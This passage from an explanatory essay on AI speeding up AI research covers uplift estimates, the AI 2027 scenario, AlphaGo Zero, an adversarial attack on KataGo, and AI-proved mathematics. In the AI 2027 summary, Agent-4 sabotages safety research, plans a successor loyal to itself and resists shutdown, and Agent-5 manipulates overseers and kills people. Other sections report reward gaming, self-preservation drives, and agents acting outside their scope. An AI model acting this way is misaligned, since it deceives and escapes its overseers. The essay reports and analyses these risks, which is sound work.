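### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, starting from METR's doubling and estimating how much AI must be helping researchers for that doubling to occur. She arrives at about tenfold in three steps.

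The first step is to separate the contribution of algorithms from that of chips. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose each used to supply half of all progress. If total progress doubles while compute grows as before, algorithmic progress has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5, to bring the total from 1 to 2. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

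The second step separates researchers from their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so that the speed of discovery is proportional to

(labour)^0.5 × (experimental compute)^0.5.

If compute has not sped up, labour has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after several months at the new pace researchers need more help than they did at the start. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 and says substantially more or less is plausible.

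The second step matters most. If a is the exponent on labour, the uplift is the speed-up in algorithms raised to the power 1/a, so a small change in a can change the uplift a lot. The table leaves out the third step.

| Exponent on labour | Uplift if algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
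| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

Kwa had used an exponent of 0.55 in July and found that a 3.5-fold uplift would be enough to double the pace of research. Cotra's exponent is almost the same, so most of the gap between that figure and her tenfold comes from the other two steps. She was asking what would double the growth of capability as a whole, part of which comes from chips that AI has not sped up, and she also allowed for ideas getting harder to find.

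The estimated uplift also depends on the starting figure. In METR's calculation with all developers, the overall pace is only 1.4 times the old one. If that is right and algorithms used to supply half of progress, they are now improving 1.8 times as fast as before. Squaring that gives an uplift of about 3.2, not far from Kwa's estimate of 2.5 from the code.

Cotra finds it striking that her tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's Slack polls. The agreement is weak evidence, because the Slack figure comes from emoji votes and hers could easily have been 4 or 20. Her inference also can't help show that AI caused the doubling, because it assumes that AI did.

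### One doubling or many

Cotra's larger worry is that the speed-up will compound, in which case, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Step 2 covers whether it is compounding, which makes a large difference to total progress. Suppose each year now brings as much progress as two years did before. If the pace stays there, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If it doubles again each year, they will bring 14 years' worth (2 + 4 + 8).

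The data do count against a third possibility, a single leap followed by a return to the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump. Adding Anthropic's newer internal models makes that hard to maintain and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This increase is not evidence of compounding, because both estimates lie well inside METR's confidence interval. Comparing one rate before October 2025 with one rate after it also cannot show whether the later rate is itself rising. Finding out would take several more models, tested on benchmarks they have not already mastered.

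A feedback loop could be working even if the pace of progress is steady, because better models could keep making researchers more productive while harder problems offset the whole gain. If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to help more every month just to keep progress at twice its old speed. For the pace to keep rising, each improvement has to more than offset the added difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate that threshold.

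Anthropic's compute has also been growing, by about threefold a year on Kwa's estimate. METR ruled out that training compute had started growing *faster*, so it cannot explain the change in pace, but it may still be needed to sustain the new pace. Anthropic's record therefore doesn't test whether software alone could drive an intelligence explosion.

Tom Davidson, who helped to develop the condition r > 1, separates these questions in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he did, because AI is already better at it than he had realised. He changed his mind less about what would happen afterwards. Progress sped up when labour grew faster but compute did not, which he takes to rule out the strongest claims that compute limits everything. But compute could still become the limit a little later, and he thinks the outcome could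 go either way. His argument against the strongest claims depends on METR's judgement that AI caused most of the speed-up, and Anthropic redacted the evidence for that judgement.

Davidson adds that fully automated research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it never accelerated further, and that people could not handle that pace. Step 3 may therefore hold without an explosion, as Ord argued about a constant tenfold speed-up.

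## AI 2027: a scenario in which people lose control

People would still be in charge of a laboratory whose models improve twice as fast as before, so step 4 of Hawking's argument, the loss of control, needs an account of how people who built an AI system lose the ability to switch it off. The most detailed account is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), a story told mostly month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material as a narrative.

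### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which designs its AI systems primarily to speed up AI research. Each system has a multiplier for how much it speeds up progress on algorithms. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. AI 2027 estimates that algorithms account for about half of AI progress and that the rest comes from more compute.

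| Date in the story | System | Multiplier | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | manage it closely, like a scatterbrained employee |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | each manage a team of AIs |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | choose research directions, but no longer need to write code |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 | mostly nothing useful, apart from the best researchers |
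| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | barely follow the work |

These figures allow for bottlenecks. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. Even so, progress in the scenario is much faster than in the economists' models. In Chan and colleagues' central estimate, research reached ten times its present pace 17 months after full automation, whereas OpenBrain reaches that pace while people are still doing part of the work.

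The staff gradually fall behind the AIs. By April 2027 they need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, so they use the older Agent-2 to help supervise it. By June, when researchers suggest an idea, the AIs often reply at once with a report showing they tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising.

OpenBrain has a written specification of how its models should behave, but training mostly rewards them for succeeding at hard tasks. Training can reward honesty only where the company can check it, and elsewhere a model does just as well by appearing honest. The models therefore end up *misaligned*, meaning that their aims differ from those their developers intended. Agent-3 is mildly misaligned and mostly tells people what they want to hear. Agent-4 works against the company. It wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it plans to make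 its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself instead of to the specification. It doesn't need to escape from its data centre to do this, because OpenBrain is about to let it design Agent-5.

OpenBrain finds evidence, but not proof, that Agent-4 is working against it. Agent-3, which tests Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, which suggests that Agent-4 had been doing that work badly on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. The company's safety team sets out the case for concern in a memo, but the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. At 50 times the ordinary pace, two months bring more than eight years of normal progress in algorithms. Step 2 therefore contributes to step 4 both by leaving people less able to check the work and by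 increasing the progress they lose if they stop to check.

### The vote and the two endings

In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story then splits into two endings, one for each decision.

In *AI 2027*'s "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of people, and it gives the committee reassuring evidence. By the end of 2027 it advises much of the US government, and people have probably had their last chance to keep control. The American and Chinese systems later agree to merge into a successor that serves both systems, and the two governments mistake this agreement for a peace treaty. In 2030 the successor kills almost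 everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share memories, then questions isolated copies about their research. The copies contradict each other, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English. Safer-1's multiplier is 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, so the company gives up its lead to get a system it can supervise. Later versions are aligned, and the committee keeps control of a superintelligence.

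AI 2027 describes the effect on jobs in nearly identical words in both endings: people lose their jobs, but AI systems in government manage the change so well that people are happy to be replaced. In this story, step 5 happens whether or not step 4 does. There is also little economic warning of step 4. When the committee votes, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only 1% in a year and is still within its historical range.

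### What is modelled and what is invented

Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. Its model for 2027 starts with estimates of how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, such as from an AI that outperforms the best programmers to one that outperforms the best researchers. It then shortens each interval according to how much AI would speed up the work. If people alone would need four years and AI made research ten times as fast throughout, the step would take about five months. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything in about a year. AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, which gives a range of about ten weeks to five years.

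Agent-4's goals do not come from that model. *AI 2027* says that researchers have reached no consensus about what goals such systems would have, and that it uses one hypothesis to be concrete. From October 2027 onward, the story relies on guesses about the strategy of systems more capable than people. *AI 2027* compares this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The story was informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, which can expose an implausible plot but can't measure how likely it is. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland describes a trade-off between detail and likelihood. He thinks a specific hypothesis can be valuable even if it is unlikely to be right.

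The scenario's guess about how AIs will reason matters almost as much as its guess about their goals. Agent-3 and Agent-4 think by passing long lists of numbers back to themselves, which carry far more information than text but which people can't read. "AI 2027" conjectured that this technique would become worthwhile by April 2027. It says that if the first systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story should be "importantly different and more optimistic". In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain regains control by going back to a model whose reasoning it can read.

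### How the predictions have fared

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an early check by an outside reader, found that everything predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, though it called these the easiest predictions to verify.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged their own predictions more harshly in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, or 75% if they averaged the individual predictions instead of the categories. The scenario had the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The descriptive predictions mostly held. For instance, AI agents for everyday errands struggled to find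 users, while coding agents spread quickly. But the leading American companies were at most two months apart, whereas the scenario had given OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months.

Progress on time horizons is hard to compare with the scenario's forecast because the original graph contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace of the published curve, but at 104% of the pace of the curve that the forecast model should have produced.

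They had predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would make algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast, but in February 2026 they thought this was too high. The scenario also has every researcher managing a team of AIs by January 2027, and by August 2026 OpenAI's agents were already working more hours than its researchers. That month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

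The AI 2027 team's forecasts moved later and then earlier again. At publication, the team considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match people generally, but their median dates were later. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best programmers was 2030. Changes to the team's model in July 2025 moved its median a year and a half later. When newspapers reported such changes as a retreat, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said the coverage contained substantial errors. By February 2026, Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029 and Lifland expected it in the early 2030s. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the whole team's forecasts moved sharply earlier.

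### Is reality ahead of the story?

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's judgement that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

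The lead appears smaller when measured by the scenario's own numbers. METR's figure covers all progress, while the scenario's multiplier covers only algorithms. If the two are separated as Cotra did, and algorithms normally supply half of progress, algorithms must improve 2.4 times as fast as usual for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. OpenBrain reaches that level around January 2027, when the latest Agent-1 would double the pace of algorithmic progress and Agent-2 triples it, so reality would be two or three months ahead of the scenario.

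METR's uncertainty matters more than this difference, because METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 or of 3. If AI caused 80% of the increase in each case, the same conversion gives multipliers of about 1.5 and 4.2. In the scenario, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and passes 4.2 soon after March 2027. Reality could therefore be more than six months behind the scenario or about five months ahead of it.

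Lifland and colleagues now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They roughly define this as AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Most of their methods gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, but the methods are less independent than they look, because many rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the runs of their old model that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

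Mowshowitz also thinks reality is several months ahead of the scenario, but he was surprised that so many people were surprised, since the companies had been saying much the same thing. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He notes that small differences in how fast an exponential process accelerates can greatly change when it reaches a given level.

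Research speed running ahead of the scenario's schedule is little evidence about the rest of the scenario, because none of these calculations measures whether a system is misaligned, whether it could hide this, or how its owners would respond to a warning.

### Why an improving AI might resist control

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Suppose a system has a goal and chooses whatever actions will best achieve it. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more ability and more resources, so the system has a reason to improve itself and acquire resources. It will achieve almost nothing if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. If someone changes its goal, its future actions will serve the new goal, so it has a reason to protect its current one. Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot that would resist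 being unplugged, even though nobody had programmed it to, because it can't win at chess while unplugged.

The argument applies to systems that plan ahead for a lasting goal. A program that answers one question and stops may have no such goal. Developers can also train a system to accept correction, though they would need to know that the training had worked. In *AI 2027*, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, because that happens every day in ordinary research. Only the collective, which can outlast any one copy, tries to preserve itself.

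Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has a related worry that training itself could produce bad goals. Training rewards models for getting high scores, which is not the same as helping people, and he thinks models are learning to game the grading. Agent-4 goes wrong in roughly this way. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. Mowshowitz reports that in a podcast that month, Christiano said a takeover could come within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Christiano's experience makes the warning worth taking seriously, but a date that close depends on forecasts of rapid progress as well as on the argument about training.

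People might also lose the ability to correct AI even if no AI resists them. The researchers who rejected the two AI-written papers in the Princeton study could spot the flaws because they had spent months on the same questions. If AI does all the experiments, fewer people will gain that kind of experience, and those who have it will fall behind. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers can no longer keep up on their own, so they use Agent-4, which they already distrust, to help build the safer model that replaces it.

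### Reasons to doubt it

Omohundro's argument poses a problem for the idea of runaway self-improvement. An AI that wants to protect its goals would put them at risk by building a more capable successor, because the successor may have different goals. The law professor Peter Salib developed this point in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). An AI that doesn't know how to pass on its goals would be in the same position as the people who built it, and might refuse to build a successor for the same reasons some people call for a pause in AI development.

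Salib's argument makes it less likely that an AI would start an intelligence explosion on its own initiative, but it is less reassuring when a company orders it to build the next system. The AI could refuse openly, which would be useful to know, or it could quietly do the work badly. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 takes the second option, holding back on research that would get it replaced until it has worked out how to make Agent-5 loyal to itself. If Agent-4 could not work that out, the intelligence explosion might slow down, but the company would still have an AI sabotaging its research.

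In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to a different part of the story. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning how much it can change in the world. They expect organisations to give AI important tasks only after it has proved reliable at less important ones, and to limit what it can do through audits, monitoring and restricted access. On this view, OpenBrain's worst mistake is letting Agent-4 run the company's cybersecurity, and a more careful company could avoid it.

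This is a good reason to doubt that AI would quickly take over hospitals or armies, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators are watching. It applies less to AI laboratories, which can adopt their own models immediately, as Anthropic has done. A good record on small tasks is also less informative if a system can tell when people are testing it. Agent-5 gains power in just the way that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, by earning trust over time. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether developers can detect a system that behaves well only when watched.

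In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It did not think Anthropic's evidence was nearly enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. Also in 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI acted outside their intended scope. METR's judgement counts against an imminent loss of control, but its main reason weakens as models become more capable.

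### What researchers and forecasters expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at the leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from nonprofits or elsewhere in industry. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, whether companies would keep such systems to themselves, and the risks.

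Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, which is close to step 3. Six worried about concentration of power, and six about people losing their jobs or relevance. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

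Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress. Some academics admitted that talking about an intelligence explosion could damage a career.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. Some participants recommended others. People who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to take part, so the study is better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. It also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

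A panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 expected much slower progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's estimates of when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (a person with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) said 2047. Lifland and colleagues give a substantial chance that AI will meet a higher standard, outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks, before 2028.

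The panel answered before METR's report appeared, but that probably explains only part of the gap of about twenty years. In February 2026 Lifland expected coding to be fully automated only in the early 2030s, but he still expected superintelligence within about two years after that. A forecaster who expects AI to remain poor at some jobs for decades can accept everything METR found at Anthropic and still answer 2050.

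## Go and mathematics: two fields in which machines overtook people

Hawking's prediction that humans could not compete came true for professional Go players in 2016 and for research mathematicians, on many of their hardest problems, in 2026. In Go, at least, the machine did not need to redesign itself to surpass humans.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The game has far too many possible positions for a computer to try them all. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate human experts, then improved by playing against itself.

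Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it combines a neural network with a search. For each position, the network gives every possible move a probability and estimates who will win. The search then runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue to choose each move. It favours moves that have turned out well in earlier simulations, and gives a bonus to moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

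Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 40% and move B only 10%. The search keeps finding that A leads to a bad position a few moves later, so it runs 320 of its 1,600 simulations on A and 1,200 on B. It then corrects the network's probabilities to match these shares, 20% for A and 75% for B.

The program plays complete games in this way, and training then adjusts the network to predict both the search's probabilities and the winner. Leaving out a small term that keeps the network's settings from growing too large, training reduces the quantity

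(z − v)² − Σ π log p.

Here z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is the network's estimate of the result, and π and p are the probabilities that the search and the network, respectively, give each move. A better network makes the next search stronger, which produces better games to learn from. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that each round improves the program slightly.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, or about 19 a second. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0, running on 4 of Google's AI chips while the older version used 48. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games, and this network beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11.

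| Version | Elo rating | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | beat the European champion in October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | beat leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | 5,185 | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

Progress slowed towards the end of training. The larger version passed AlphaGo Master after 21 days, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. It had therefore gone from random moves to a rating of about 4,860 in three weeks, but it gained only about 330 points in the next 19 days. A player with a 330-point lead still wins almost nine games in ten.

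The learning method stayed the same throughout. Training changed the settings of AlphaGo Zero's network, but people had chosen the network's size, its structure and the rules of the search. In Silver and colleagues' tests, two of these human choices greatly improved play. A newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more.

AlphaGo Zero shows that people can fall too far behind to catch up even when neither step 1 nor step 2 of Hawking's argument has happened. A fixed learning method took a few days to surpass what players had worked out over thousands of years, because it could play as many games as needed and the rules allowed each one to be scored automatically at the end.

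### What the players learned from it

Lee Sedol said the match had made him question human creativity and realise he must study Go more. He retired in 2019, telling the Yonhap news agency that even the world's best player would now face something unbeatable. Silver and Hassabis were more hopeful, and expected AI to multiply human ingenuity.

Professional Go has unusually complete records, so researchers could measure how well people played over time. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. For each move, they used KataGo, a freely available superhuman program, to find the move it rated best in the same position. They scored the human move by how much winning chance it gave up compared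 with KataGo's choice. If KataGo's choice would have left the player with a 52% chance of winning and the actual move left 49%, the move scored 97 out of 100.

The quality of professional Go play had barely changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Familiar moves improved by an average of about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains could add up to roughly 18 percentage points against an opponent who had not improved.

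After AlphaGo, players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game. The first new move in a game had typically scored about 0.6 points lower than a familiar one, but that gap shrank to about 0.1 points.

Memorising the programs' moves cannot explain all of the improvement. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though by move 21 almost every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before. Shin and colleagues do not claim to have proved that greater novelty caused the better play. Players may simply have understood the game better and experimented more as a result.

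How Go players learned from AI matters for other fields. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that seeing an AI's reasoning seems to improve human play, while seeing only its moves may do little. A player using a program such as KataGo can try a different move and immediately see the program's reply and the change in winning chances.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly the fights in different parts of the board depended on each other. This kind of complexity peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled above its earlier level. AlphaGo cannot fully explain the rise, because it began after 2008, soon after weaker programs such as Crazy Stone had appeared. Human players' error rates still climb through the late middle game, when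 many fights are open at once, while the programs' error rates stay low.

### Ten years later

Go players improved, but they did not catch up with the machines. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in a handicap match. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported the win as an encouraging sign of what people can do. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that Shin began each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while he thought.

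Shin still lost the first game badly, and said afterwards that he had doubted whether he could win even one. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*. Since he had started about 17 points ahead, KataGo made up about 12 points in the second game and about 6 in the third. He played somewhat better than these figures suggest, because a player who is ahead can sensibly give up points for safety. According to 羊城晚报, people facing a program of this kind do best to avoid fights and protect their handicap lead.

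Sponsors still pay for human Go. Shin received 250 million won (about $170,000) and a car for the KataGo match. Wang Xinghao of China received 300 million won for winning the LG Cup in June 2026, and the runner-up received 100 million (Star News Korea, 2026). By November, Shin's career prize money had reached 11 billion won (about $7.5 million), a record for a Korean player (권, 2026, *바둑으로 110억원 번 신진서 9단, 박정환 꺾고 韓 통산 상금 1위*).

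Prizes of this size suggest that sponsors still expect an audience for games between people, ten years after a machine became the best player. They are poor evidence of how ordinary professionals and Go teachers have fared, because their incomes could have fallen while the stars did well. A player's career total also keeps growing even if prizes shrink.

### A blind spot in the machine

People did find one way to beat the top programs without a handicap. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a second program to look for weaknesses in KataGo. This program learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of connected stones and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger in time, even when it searched up to ten million steps per move. One of the researchers, an amateur player, learned the trick and used it without computer help to beat several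 superhuman programs convincingly.

People handle these positions easily. The programs' strengths and weaknesses differ from those of humans, and an early sign of this had appeared in AlphaGo Zero's training. The program learned ladders late, although human beginners learn these long capturing sequences early.

KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result and found that a new version of the ring attack beat the December 2023 program in 65% of games. The developers then added positions from that attack, and the researchers trained another attack, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 program with a large search. The original attack had succeeded more often, so the extra training helped but did not remove the weakness.

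This result is encouraging for step 4, the loss of control, because it shows that a system far better than people on average can still have a flaw that an amateur can exploit. But players had not found the flaw through ordinary play. Researchers needed a second AI and a copy of KataGo that they could attack as often as they liked, and an AI system working against its owners might not allow that. The result is also worrying because the same kind of flaw could affect the AI systems that people use to supervise other AI systems. A supervisor that is reliable in ordinary cases may fail against an opponent that has searched for its weak point.

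### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Go players had years to study a few programs, while mathematicians had a few months. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates the change in mathematics to about mid-May 2026, when it became clear that AI could solve some of the subject's hardest problems.

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). One agent running day and night would need about a hundred years to do that much work.

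Four weeks later, on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in one day, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Mowshowitz reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. A mathematician reading one manuscript a week would need almost 14 years to finish them.

Later that month OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had built many other results. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any set of answers to n yes-or-no questions meets every condition on a list. Each condition requires at least one of three given answers. There are 2ⁿ sets of answers to try. Better methods had reduced the base below 2, but the hypothesis was that the time needed would always grow at least as fast as cⁿ for some fixed c above 1. The new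 algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any such exponential. Anthropic published its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the main algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

### Trusting a proof before reading it

Checking a difficult proof used to take specialists months or years, and producing these results so quickly would have been of little use if every one had needed that. Many of them came with a version in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. A Lean proof spells out the definitions, the theorem and every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. A proof with a gap fails this check, even if it looks convincing in prose.

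A reader who trusts the kernel has to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it, which might take up 200 lines of a 50,000-line formal proof. Those lines need careful reading because the kernel cannot check whether a definition means what its author intended. For example, someone might prove that all fluids of a certain type blow up, but accidentally define the type so that no fluid belongs to it. The proof would be valid but would establish nothing about any fluid.

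About 45% of OpenAI's October papers had computer-checkable code, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes formal proof. The rest depended on slower kinds of checking. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error.

Mathematicians can be sure that a theorem is true without understanding why. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, mathematicians told NPR that the solution was not teaching them much (Brumfiel, 2026, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*). Go players had faced a similar problem, and they seem to have improved by studying the programs' reasoning as well as their moves. Mathematicians would need proofs that make the main ideas clear, and a proof can pass a computer check without doing so.

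They can sometimes supply the explanation quickly themselves. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs of that result within days. But that result was famous, and many experts were waiting to read it. Few of the 372 problems are likely to get as much attention.

This is a concrete example of step 3. Computer checking has removed the wait for people to decide whether a proof is correct. The time people need to understand the proof, teach it and build on it has shortened much less, and that is the delay that matters if people are to keep directing mathematics.

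### How much of the work was the machine's?

The 88 hours do not include the human work that came before. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a statement about unpublished work in which he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had constructed similar blow-ups for several related equations. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay signed only by "a worried Belgian researcher", goes through the statement.

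Buckmaster credited the method's basic ideas to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed them over several years, and thought Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. He also acknowledged a lot of help from Claude and from OpenAI's Codex, though he found some of their early drafts almost unreadable. OpenAI's manuscript names a single author, "OPENAI". The essay objects that this makes it impossible to tell which parts came from earlier research, which from the company's staff and which from the agents.

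The more serious dispute is whether OpenAI drew on private work. Buckmaster says the company took up the method after hearing of his results with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen their work, and told Live Science that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Outsiders cannot settle this without the company's records.

The answer affects how fast the machines really were. If the agents started from nothing, they did in four days what people had failed to do in decades. If they started from a nearly ready method, they quickly finished work that people had begun, which would still be remarkable but would be weaker evidence that AI can do without the people who come up with new approaches. The October release raises the same question on a smaller scale. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026),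 Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. The trick and two papers that used it turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned.

People working with AI also went further than OpenAI's agents had. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid can blow up with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported on his blog.

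### What mathematicians expect to do

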